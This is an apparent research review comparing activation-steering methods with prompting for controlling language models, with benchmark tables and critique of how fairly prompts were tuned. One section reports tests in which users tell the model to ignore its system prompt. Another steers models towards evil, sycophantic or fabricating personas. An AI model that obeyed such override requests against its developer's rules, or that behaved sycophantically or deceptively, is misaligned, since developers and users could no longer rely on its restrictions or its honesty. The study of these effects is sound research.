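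In their results, SAE features almost matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must have come from relevance and fluency. When asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a "China" feature recommended the Forbidden City. The answer got full marks for the concept but zero overall. At its best, the method gave an odd but usable answer. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

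Some of the zeros were the judge's mistakes. A "cavalry" feature produced a story about a hungry horse, and a "Spain" feature produced code comments in Spanish, but the judge scored both zero for the concept. It also made mistakes in the other direction, such as giving full marks for relevance to a list of dinosaur-themed names for a channel about applying to graduate school. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o mini did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

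They also object that prompting is a hard standard, since the model's developers trained it to respond to prompts. This is true and may explain the result, but it doesn't help someone choose between prompting and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen seem to accept this. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage", less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature matches its label.

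### Goodfire's Auto Steer

Two tests of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured whether models could be made to behave in a certain way, rather than to mention things as in AxBench. The user types a request such as "be funny". The tool generates examples that do and don't fit the request, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and works out new values for those features. Because Auto Steer combines several features and picks them by comparing examples, a single bad label should affect it less.

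The first test, a week-long project in January 2025, used ten goals, thirty prompts per goal, and Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most prompts were everyday requests, such as to explain how a computer works. GPT-4o mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. On most goals, adding the goal to the end of the prompt changed behaviour at least as much as Auto Steer did, and Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. In the worst case, a model steered to be creative filled its story about a magical forest with the word "ideas". Auto Steer's choice of features was part of the problem. On the larger model, Auto Steer scored lower on both ratings than a simpler method in which a language model picked three features from a list of ten.

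*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used 14 goals and, unlike AxBench, a task with right answers. The models reasoned step by step through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three from each subject. GPT-4o mini again rated the behaviour and coherence of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
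| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

This time Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 20 points of accuracy and half of its coherence rating. The losses were largest for goals that don't suit an exam, such as humour, and for the goal of being educational, even though it does suit one. When steered to be educational, the smaller model got 24.7% of the questions right, about what it would have got by guessing. Some of these losses are formatting errors, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag.

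Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Their evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the prompt hardly worked. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the behaviour rating by only 0.02 points, and a prompt that changes almost nothing will preserve accuracy. A model of this size can very likely be funny on request, so the request for humour may have got lost among the instructions for answering the question. A firmer prompt, perhaps with an example of a funny solution, would have been a better test of what prompting can do and how much it reduces accuracy.

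They also note that they tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. A weaker setting might have matched the prompt's small effect with little damage. The experiment therefore compares a strong intervention with a very weak one, much as Braun and colleagues did with sentiment in their smallest model.

Both tests support AxBench's finding that steering with SAE features lowers text quality more than prompting does, and they extend it from subjects to behaviour. The accuracy figures add new evidence, because AxBench's judge would have missed a wrong answer on the right topic. The two tests gave conflicting results on whether steering can at least produce a stronger effect than a prompt, and the one that favours steering used a prompt that had almost no effect. The tests are also not fully independent of AxBench or of each other, because all three used GPT-4o mini as the judge and both later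 tests used the same tool.

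## Steering methods trained to match or beat prompts

In *AxBench*, the best single steering vector reached 59% of prompting's score on the 9-billion-parameter model. Since then, researchers have found better ways to train vectors, including training them to copy a prompt's effect on a model's activations. The best of these methods now score slightly higher than the benchmark's prompts. But researchers tuned these methods much more than the prompts, and several make answers less relevant or less accurate than a prompt does.

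### RePS

ReFT-r1, the best vector in *AxBench*, was trained only to make answers containing the concept more likely. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop AxBench, argue that this kind of training limited how well vectors could steer. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one ordinary and one that includes the concept. In one example, the request is for minor noble houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling. The ordinary answer is a plain list. In the other, which GPT-4o mini wrote, fortunes "can flip faster than a deck of cards" and one house blooms like chips on a roulette table.

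RePS trains the vector in two directions. When the vector is added, the answer with the concept should be the more likely one. When the vector's direction is missing from the activations, the ordinary answer should be. To remove the direction, RePS computes

h′ = h − (max(0, h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). An activation that points away from v, such as (−3, 1), does not change.

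Let c be the answer with the concept and y the ordinary answer. L is an answer's average log-probability per token, which is closer to zero for likelier answers. RePS computes two margins:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ L(c) − L(y), with the vector added

Δ⁻ = β⁻ L(y) − L(c), with the direction removed

Training adjusts v to reduce

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so the loss falls as the margins grow. The weight β⁺ depends on how unlikely the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept. It equals log p(y) − log p(c) for the whole answers, or 1 if that is larger, and β⁻ is the same with y and c swapped. Since an answer about noble houses and roulette is very unlikely, β⁺ is usually large, and training concentrates on making that answer likelier.

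Suppose β⁺ is 2 and, with the vector added, L(c) is −3 and L(y) is −1. Then Δ⁺ is −5 and its part of the loss is about 5. If training changes L(c) to −1 and L(y) to −2, Δ⁺ rises to 0 and that part of the loss falls to 0.69.

RePS is "reference-free" because it doesn't reward the steered model for staying close to the original. BiPO, an earlier objective of the kind Turner and Kurzeja used on Gemini, includes that reward. Wu and colleagues suspected that the reward would prevent drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. In their tests on the two Gemma 2 models, vectors trained with BiPO never scored above 0.22 out of 2.

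RePS also varies the steering strength during training. Researchers usually train a vector at a strength of 1 and search for a better strength afterwards. For Gemma 2, RePS instead picks a strength at random from ten values between 2 and 20 at each training step. The learned vectors have a length of about 20 to 30, which is small compared with the activations, so without a multiplier training would have to lengthen them gradually. Scores varied much more between tuning runs when the strength was not randomized.

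These are the AxBench scores for a single vector. The "likelihood" column gives scores for vectors trained only to make the answer with the concept likely, using the same random strengths.

| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector, likelihood | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
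| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS, a new training objective, improved the steering vector in all six settings but beat the prompt in only one, on the smallest model. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, the score rose from 0.630 with ReFT-r1 to 0.892 with RePS. More than half of that gain came from random steering strengths and better tuning, before the new objective was applied. On the two largest models, the objective itself added no more than 0.04.

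The Gemma 3 scores cover 100 concepts instead of 500 and allow answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, so they aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 scores. Wu and colleagues chose the longer limit after testing prompted models at several lengths, because nearly all of them scored higher when they could write more. Scores under AxBench's original limit therefore probably understate what prompts can do.

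AxBench also puts trained methods at a disadvantage because its training and test requests can differ in kind. For a mathematical concept, it takes the training requests from collections of maths problems, but it tests every concept on general requests. Prompting avoids this mismatch because it needs no training. Wu and colleagues corrected the mismatch for Gemma 3, and prompting still led on both models.

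### HyperSteer

Training a RePS vector takes about five to eight minutes per concept, while prompting for a new concept only requires writing a sentence. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tried to make steering as convenient by training a second network to generate the vector. The user gives this network an instruction, such as "answer using C++ syntax", and it outputs a vector for the main model. *AxBench* had included a simpler version of this method, whose vectors scored 0.466 on the 9-billion-parameter model.

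The second network starts as a copy of the main model with its last layers removed. Sun and colleagues trained it to produce vectors that make the desired answers likely, using about 16,000 of AxBench's concepts, each with 72 requests and answers. They compared three versions. The first takes only the steering instruction as input and always produces the same vector for a given instruction. The second also takes the user's request. The third uses attention to access the main model's activations on that request, so it can adapt the vector to the answer the model is about to give.

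| Second network reads | 2B, seen concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, seen concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Instruction and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Instruction and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| (Prompting, for comparison) | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

On the larger model, the best version of HyperSteer scored 1.091 against 1.075 for prompting, and Sun and colleagues describe the two as on par. That result holds only for concepts the network saw in training, though the requests were new. On new concepts, HyperSteer scored 0.934 and prompting scored 1.091. New concepts are the fairer test, because such a network is meant to avoid training for each concept. Even on new concepts, HyperSteer beat ReFT-r1 vectors trained specifically for them.

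HyperSteer's score on new concepts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so more data might close the gap, but training would take more compute. The method already needs a second network almost as large as the main one, and the user still has to write the instruction that would otherwise go into the prompt.

### Prompt Steering Replacement

Heyman and Vandeputte approached the problem from the prompt's side. They had found that a prompt changes some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, so they designed a vector whose strength can vary in the same way. They call the method Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). For token i, it computes

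h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v

λ(hᵢ) = max(0, w · hᵢ + b)

The vector v sets the direction, as in ordinary steering. A second vector, w, and a number, b, determine how strongly to steer at each token, based on that token's activation. Suppose w · h is 5, 0.5 and −2 at three tokens and b is −1. Then λ is 4, 0 and 0, and the method steers only at the first token. The overall strength α remains adjustable.

To train a PSR, the researchers run the model twice over a response that follows an instruction, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without. They then adjust v, w and b so that steering the run without the instruction brings its activations as close as possible, in squared error, to those of the run with it. One version steers a single layer and counts the error in that layer and every later one. The other steers all layers, with a separate v, w and b for each, and trains them together.

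Prompts sometimes fail, so in the personality experiments a model judge scored every prompted response for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded any that scored below half the maximum on either. During training, they also set α to the judge's trait score, so that a mildly flattering response trains PSR to steer mildly. Filtering lets PSR learn only from responses where the prompt worked, so it can do better than the prompt itself.

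On AxBench, the responses came from GPT-4o mini instead of the steered model. These are the results at layer 20, or at all layers, for interventions trained to match the prompted activations:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One layer, constant strength | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, learned strengths (PSR) | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All layers, constant strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
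| All layers, learned strengths (PSR) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The all-layer PSR beat the prompt on both models. Most of its advantage over the single-layer methods came from steering every layer. On the larger model, learning a strength for each token added 0.067 when the method steered all layers and nothing when it steered one. Wu and colleagues had also tried learned strengths and reported no significant gain. It is a little surprising that learned strengths matter so much less than the number of layers, since Heyman and Vandeputte designed them to copy prompts more faithfully.

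The judge's separate ratings show how steering beat the prompt. The ratings below for the prompt come from a new run of the benchmark, in which the prompt scored 0.720 and 1.054 overall.

| Rating (0 to 2) | 2B, prompt | 2B, PSR | 9B, prompt | 9B, PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.719 | 1.064 | 1.055 | 1.202 |
| Relevance | 1.760 | 1.427 | 1.858 | 1.743 |
| Fluency | 1.072 | 1.042 | 1.132 | 1.096 |

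PSR expressed the concept more, but its answers were less relevant and slightly less fluent. On the smaller model, relevance fell almost as much as concept expression rose. This tradeoff raises the AxBench score because an answer without the concept scores 0, however relevant it is. Someone who cares more about relevant answers than about seeing the concept every time would still choose the prompt.

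### Personas at equal coherence

The personality experiments allow a cleaner comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and had a judge score 200 answers per trait. They then searched for the α at which the steered answers were exactly as coherent as the prompted ones, and compared how strongly each set showed the trait. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over the three traits.

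| Model | Prompt | Difference in means | PSR, one layer | PSR, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 66.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

The all-layer PSR beat the prompt on every model, by 12 points on Qwen but by a point or less on the two Llama models. Filtering probably explains much of Qwen's margin, since Qwen followed the instructions least well and the training data left out its failures. A constant strength at all layers did about as well as the all-layer PSR, and reached 95.8 on the smallest model. Learned strengths did help in a single layer, adding 9 to 25 points.

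When the researchers accepted a coherence of 80 out of 100, the single-layer PSR scored 98.8 on Llama 3.1 8B and appeared to beat the prompt, but it scored 21 points below the prompt when their coherence was matched.

The comparison still favours steering in one respect. The framework supplies five written instructions for each trait, and the judge that scored the test also chose the best responses to all five for PSR to learn from. Nobody used the judge to choose the best instruction or improve it. For Qwen in particular, one of the five may have worked much better than the average.

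*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar results for a method that steers within a small subspace instead of always along one direction. The method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, the "Big Five" personality traits and emotion, on all three models tried. On AxBench, it improved on the strongest other steering method by about 0.3 points, but prompting remained ahead. Prompts may be better at getting a model to mention a subject than at changing its manner.

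### Format instructions

Format instructions differ in that a program can check whether an answer follows them, and they often contain a detail that the answer must get right. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of format instruction from IFEval, a test of instruction following, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or answering in a given number of sections. They fixed PSR's steering strength, α, at 1 instead of tuning it for this test. The table shows the percentage of correctly formatted answers for the all-layer version of PSR, which was trained to make correct responses likely because matching activations worked less well for these instructions.

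| Model | Prompt, all 12 types | PSR, all 12 types | Prompt, 7 types | PSR, 7 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 78.1 |

With all 12 types included, PSR won on one model, came close on two and lost by 14 points on Gemma 2 9B. Five of the types contain a detail that varies, as in "include two sections" or "include three sections". Heyman and Vandeputte trained one intervention per type, so the intervention is the same whichever number the user asks for. Without those five types, PSR won on three of the four models, with slightly more coherent answers on those three.

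Details such as the number of sections are part of what makes prompts useful, though leaving them out is reasonable for judging whether an intervention can impose a fixed format. A user can change a prompt from requesting two sections to three by editing one word, while steering would need another trained intervention or a way to encode the number in the vector.

Gemma 2 9B followed written instructions best, and it was the only model on which PSR lost both comparisons. Its steered answers were much less coherent than its prompted ones, scoring 82 against 95. A version of PSR trained to match activations avoided this loss, scoring 95, but its accuracy of 71.3% was almost the same as the other version's and still below the prompt's.

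In their plain-language conference summary, Heyman and Vandeputte write that PSR is not yet a drop-in replacement for prompting because it targets single instructions, not full system prompts. A system prompt may contain dozens of instructions, some of which apply only in certain situations.

### Vectors on four prompt tokens

Most of the methods so far keep changing the activations while the model writes its answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt, and the model then writes without further intervention. Later tokens can still attend to the altered ones, much as they attend to a written instruction. *One Token Can Be Enough* had shown in theory how a changed input token might stand in for an added one, and this method tests a similar idea in practice.

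Bao and colleagues also train the strength α together with the vector v, so nobody has to search for a strength for each concept. This is difficult because the two are multiplied. If a training step changes them by Δα and Δv, the product αv changes by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

They require each of these terms to stay about the same size as models get wider, so that both the strength and the vector keep learning and neither makes training unstable. For a model with n numbers in each activation, this means the product of the two learning rates (the sizes of the training steps) can't depend on n. They chose a rate proportional to √n for the strength and to 1/√n for the vector, and scaled the starting values the same way.

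On AxBench, the resulting vectors beat prompting on the smallest and largest of three models:

| Model | Prompt | RePS vector at every token | Vector at four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that prompting stops improving above 9 billion parameters, while steering vectors keep improving as models get larger. The Gemma 3 results make this doubtful because prompting scored 1.547, well above the RePS vector, although longer answers account for part of the prompting score.

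The 0.042 lead on Qwen may also be luck, because the test covered only 100 concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared two trained methods on 500 AxBench concepts and put the uncertainty in their difference at about ±0.025. With 100 concepts and similar variation, the uncertainty would be about ±0.057, which is larger than the Qwen lead. PSR's lead of 0.045 on Gemma 2 9B was measured on 500 concepts, so by the same estimate it is probably real.

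A further test asked for more than AxBench does. Bao and colleagues steered the models towards 50 concepts while they solved grade-school maths problems, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. AxBench's requests are often only about 20 tokens long. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B, with vectors trained on pairs of answers:

| Method | Correct answers | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.0% | – |
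| Prompt | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at four tokens | 79.2% | 1.08 |
| Vector at every token | 6.9% | 0.90 |

The prompt did best on both measures, on the same model where the four-token vector had scored highest on AxBench. The vector applied at every token destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, although the same kind of vector scored 0.982 on AxBench, not far below the prompt. AxBench can't detect this damage because, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* points out, the only side effects it checks for are loss of fluency and failure to follow the request.

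The four-token vectors did much less damage, but they seem to lose their influence in long prompts. On the two Gemma models, their steering scores in the maths test were only 0.39 and 0.58, against 1.03 and 1.33 for prompting. On a general knowledge test, they came closer to the prompt, within 2 to 6 points on all three models.

### The prompt that nobody tuned

In these AxBench comparisons, a language model still wrote the prompts and nobody revised them. Jørgensen and Hansen report the average because "there are no parameters to select for prompting". But a prompt has many settings to choose, including how forcefully it is worded, whether it comes before or after the request, and how many examples it includes.

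Researchers put much more work into the steering settings than into the prompts. Wu and colleagues made about 1,000 tuning runs, then chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. They also used DSPy and MIPRO, two tools for optimising prompts, to try to improve the training examples for their vectors, but this helped little. They describe no similar effort to improve the prompts they compared with the vectors. The four-token vectors need no separate choice of strength because training sets it, but Bao and colleagues did tune other settings on a few concepts beforehand.

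Tuning can change the ranking on this benchmark. In *AxBench*, LoRA scored 0.641 on Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, below the prompt's 0.731. Wu and colleagues got 0.793 from a LoRA trained with RePS. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, which chose each concept's learning rate using the other 499 concepts, reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model and 0.867 for a shift adapter, a lighter method. The set-ups differ in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole rise, but the rise is nearly twice PSR's lead over the prompt on that model. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tuning the steering method for each concept instead of using shared settings added 0.14 to 0.19 points.

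Nobody knows whether prompts would gain as much. On Gemma 2 2B, the AxBench prompt rates 1.76 out of 2 for relevance but only 0.72 for the concept. A more insistent prompt might trade some relevance for a higher concept rating, as PSR did. It might also fail, because a model this small doesn't always follow even insistent instructions.

A fair test would need few resources. For each concept, GPT-4o mini could write 14 prompts that differ in firmness and in the number of examples. The researchers would score them on the five requests now used to choose the steering strength, then report the best prompt's score on the other five. A program such as GEPA could also revise the prompts based on their failures. If the all-layer PSR still scored higher, that would be much better evidence that steering can beat a well-designed prompt.

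The examples in the prompt should come from the vector's training data. For each concept, that data includes 72 answers in which GPT-4o mini works the concept in, often cleverly. The vector learns from all of them, while the prompted model gets an instruction. The prompts Wu and colleagues used may contain examples, but only ones the prompt's writer made up. Five or ten of the 72 answers would fit easily into a prompt and show the model what a good answer looks like.

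The extra data can't be the whole reason for the vectors' success, because other methods had it too. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, a LoRA trained with RePS on the same pairs scored 0.631, compared with 0.892 for the vector. Good vectors seem to use a small amount of data efficiently, at least with the settings Wu and colleagues tried.

PSR's wins give only limited support to the hope that steering can bring out behaviour that no prompt can. In the persona experiments, PSR learned only from responses that the same model had written under a prompt. It made that behaviour more frequent, which is valuable if a prompt works only 70% of the time, but prompting could already produce it. On AxBench, the model learned from GPT-4o mini's answers and could in principle pick up something that its own prompts wouldn't produce. To find out whether it did, someone would have to put those answers in the prompt.

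## Combining the two, and cases where prompts fail

A developer who can add a vector to a model can also give it a prompt, so the two methods can be used together. In tests on format, length and word choice, models usually followed an instruction more often when a vector was added, though their output was sometimes less coherent. Researchers have also found a few settings where a vector worked better than a prompt. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the prompt was, and in some cases it was a single general sentence.

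### Adding a vector to an instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made vectors from written instructions. For "answer in lowercase", for example, they took the difference in means between requests with and without the instruction, at the last token of the input. Rescaled to length 1, this is the direction u. For format instructions, they then set the strength separately at each token:

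c = z̄ − h · u

Here h is the token's activation, and z̄ is the average of h · u over the prompts that contained the instruction. Adding cu brings every token's value along u to z̄. If z̄ is 10, a token at 4 gets a strength of 6 and a token at 12 gets −2. This limits oversteering, but it differs from prompting, whose effect Heyman and Vandeputte measured as uneven.

Stolfo and colleagues used separate data to choose a layer for each instruction. They rejected layers that made the output too repetitive, and left the vector out if no layer helped. They tested the vectors on instructions from IFEval. Heyman and Vandeputte later reran the format tests with the original code and added a coherence score out of 100. The middle columns show the percentage of answers in the right format.

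| Model | Neither | Vector | Instruction | Both | Coherence, instruction | Coherence, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 29.0 | 72.5 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 39.1 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.8 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 30.8 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The vector alone did far worse than the instruction alone on every model. Adding the vector to the instruction raised scores by 9 points on Phi-3 and 12 on Gemma 2 2B, but by little on the other two models. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B also lost the most coherence, about 5 points each.

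On Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, Stolfo and colleagues got more answers entirely in lowercase or capitals with the vector alone than with the instruction alone, a result the averages don't show. Steering may suit letter case because the same rule applies to every word. The vector did badly when each answer had to end with a different given sentence, because a vector averaged over many such instructions doesn't preserve the particular sentence.

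Better training increased the benefit of combining the two. With the instruction in the prompt, the single-layer version of Prompt Steering Replacement reached between 83% and 93% on the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained an ordinary constant vector. On Phi-3, it was useless alone, with 11.6% accuracy, but adding it to the instruction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9%. A vector can therefore improve on an instruction even when it can't replace it. One likely reason is that the instruction supplies details, such as how many sections to write, and the vector makes the model less likely to neglect them.

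These results don't show that the combination beats a better prompt. Stolfo and colleagues used about 450 examples of each format instruction to make the vector and choose the layer, but the prompt gave the instruction as a user might write it. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, or adding a correctly formatted example, might have produced some of the same improvement without steering.

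Some of the lost quality comes from the constraint itself, since the instruction alone lowered Phi-3's coherence from 92.4 to 84.6. Stolfo and colleagues also had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then check the answers against them. By this measure, steering without an instruction lowered quality about as much as the written instruction did. Some steered answers still failed badly. Steered towards capital letters, Phi-3 filled a list with near-identical lines about a film villain's redemption. In another answer, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original 13 American colonies.

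*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* proposes DIRECTER, a method for limiting such damage. It strengthens the instruction's influence by scaling the keys and values that the model has stored for earlier tokens. At each step, it compares the steered and unsteered probabilities for the next token, and adjusts the steering if the result looks implausible.

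### Length and particular words

Steering is well suited to controlling length because a vector's strength can be adjusted. Stolfo and colleagues made a conciseness vector from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and applied it to Phi-3 at several strengths. One film plot was 324 words long without steering, 228 at strength 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40.

They also added the vector at strength 20 to prompts that set a limit of one to five sentences, and the model kept to each of the five limits more often. This is an easy test for a vector that shortens answers, because a shorter answer is more likely to be within the limit. A harder test required an exact number of sentences. They made a separate vector for each number, and steering significantly improved accuracy for four of the five. A prompt can specify any number without a new vector, but small models evidently often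 miscount.

Prompts have a different problem when a word must be left out, because the instruction has to mention the word. One model that was told not to use "step" wrote "By following these steps". Stolfo and colleagues first made steering vectors from such instructions, but many of the vectors made the forbidden word more likely. They got better results by subtracting a vector for including the word. When the prompt also contained the instruction, the model wrote "comprehensive guide" instead of "steps".

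Steering reduced the use of forbidden words both with and without an instruction, so here it improved on prompting alone. But anyone who can change a model's activations can also block particular tokens, which would be simpler for banning one word. Steering may be more useful for keeping a model off a whole subject.

### When a user overrides the prompt

Wu and colleagues tested this use with their RePS vectors. They applied each vector at a negative strength to suppress its concept, and compared it with a prompt written by GPT-4o mini that told the model to avoid the concept. They rewrote the requests to invite the concept. They scored answers as in AxBench but reversed the concept rating, so an answer could score up to 2 if it was fluent, relevant and free of the concept.

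In a second test, the user asked the model to ignore its system prompt. The test covered 20 rules about the form or content of an answer, and a program checked whether the model followed them.

| Model | Ordinary use, prompt | Ordinary use, vector | Overridden, prompt | Overridden, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

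In ordinary use, the prompt did better than the vector on both models and on all the Gemma 2 models. When the user tried to override the prompt, the vector scored at least twice as high. The reversal is clear, but the size of the drop between the tests means little because they used different concepts and scoring.

The result is also plausible, because a user's message can contradict an instruction but can't remove a vector that the developer adds on every run. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions better is also more likely to obey an instruction to ignore earlier ones, which may be why the prompt scored lower on the larger model. The vector didn't fully resist such instructions either, as its scores were well below 2.

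The prompt was reasonable but could have been stronger. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have no separate role for system prompts, so the developer's instruction reaches the model in the same message as the user's. Other developers train their models to give system prompts priority, and those models might better resist attempts to override the instruction. The instruction's position also matters, though its effect differed between tests. In the test above, putting the instruction after the user's message lowered the prompt's scores to 0.171 and 0.135. In another test of overridden instructions, on the 12-billion-parameter model, an instruction in that position did about as well as the vector, and one placed first did much worse. A developer who needs a restriction to hold could use a vector and a prompt together.

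### Synthetic data in low-resource languages

*One Token Can Be Enough* reports that prompting balances control and quality better than steering, most clearly when a model has to mention a given concept. This advantage could be smaller when the desired trait is hard to put into words, such as sounding like a native writer of Amharic.

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, tested something close to this. They used four Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to write short labelled texts in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and German. They then trained a small classifier on the texts and measured how well it identified the sentiment or topic of text written by people, since better training data should produce a better classifier.

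They made a "quality" vector for each language by translating human-written text into another language and back, then subtracting the average activations for the translated text from those for the original. A second kind of vector contrasted each language with the other ten. The quality vectors worked more reliably, especially in early layers. Adding them there raised the classifier's F1 score by an average of 2.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the model, when the prompt had no examples, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points when it included examples written by people. For Amharic on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 13.1 points without examples but only 2.4 with them.

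The prompt with examples is a strong baseline because earlier work had found this approach the best available for such data, so the smaller gains over it are the more interesting ones. But Cegin and colleagues compared each prompt with the same prompt plus a vector, so they showed that steering adds to a prompt and did not test whether a vector could replace the examples.

Tuning the steering strength probably inflates the gains. For each language and task, they tried four strengths and kept the one whose classifier did best on validation data. Each classifier learned from so few texts, 100 in the sentiment task, that luck must affect its score, so generating four datasets from the unsteered prompt and keeping the best might also have improved its results. When they used one strength for all languages and both tasks, adding early-layer quality vectors to the prompt without examples helped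 in 80% of cases, down from 98%. With examples in the prompt, the share of cases that improved fell by 25 to 30 percentage points.

### Reducing social bias

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) made eight steering vectors to reduce bias, each for one social category such as age, gender or race. They used training questions from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. Steering improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ and, on two other bias tests, by 8.3% (CLEAR-Bias) and 1% (StereoSet). It beat prompting in every comparison and finetuning in 12 of 17. It also had the smallest effect on MMLU scores of the four methods tested.

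The competing prompt was weak. *Shifting Perspectives* describes it as one sentence before each question: "Ensure that your answers are fair and unbiased, and do not contain stereotypes." Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". For example, a passage may mention an old man and a young man without indicating which is forgetful. The vectors came from BBQ questions and could capture this pattern, but the prompt didn't mention it. A fairer comparison would have used a prompt telling the model to choose "unknown" unless the passage gives the answer, perhaps with two or three examples.

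The much smaller gain on StereoSet also suggests that the vectors partly encode how to answer BBQ questions. The comparison with finetuning is better evidence for steering, because finetuning used the same BBQ data. The study therefore supports steering as an efficient use of labelled questions, but provides little evidence about what a good prompt could do.

### Taking risks and describing oneself as a risk-taker

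A model can also adopt a trait in words without acting on it. In October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues measured both what models say about themselves and how they behave, in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played two games from psychology, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and may lose it by going too far. The models also filled in two questionnaires about personality and willingness to take risks. The researchers counted a steering vector as effective only if it clearly outdid random vectors.

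Steering vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire, but changed how the models played games in none of the 40 combinations tested. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations and affected questionnaire answers only weakly. Vectors made from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game affected both, but about two thirds of their effect on play disappeared when the researchers removed directions linked to surface features, mostly a general preference for larger quantities.

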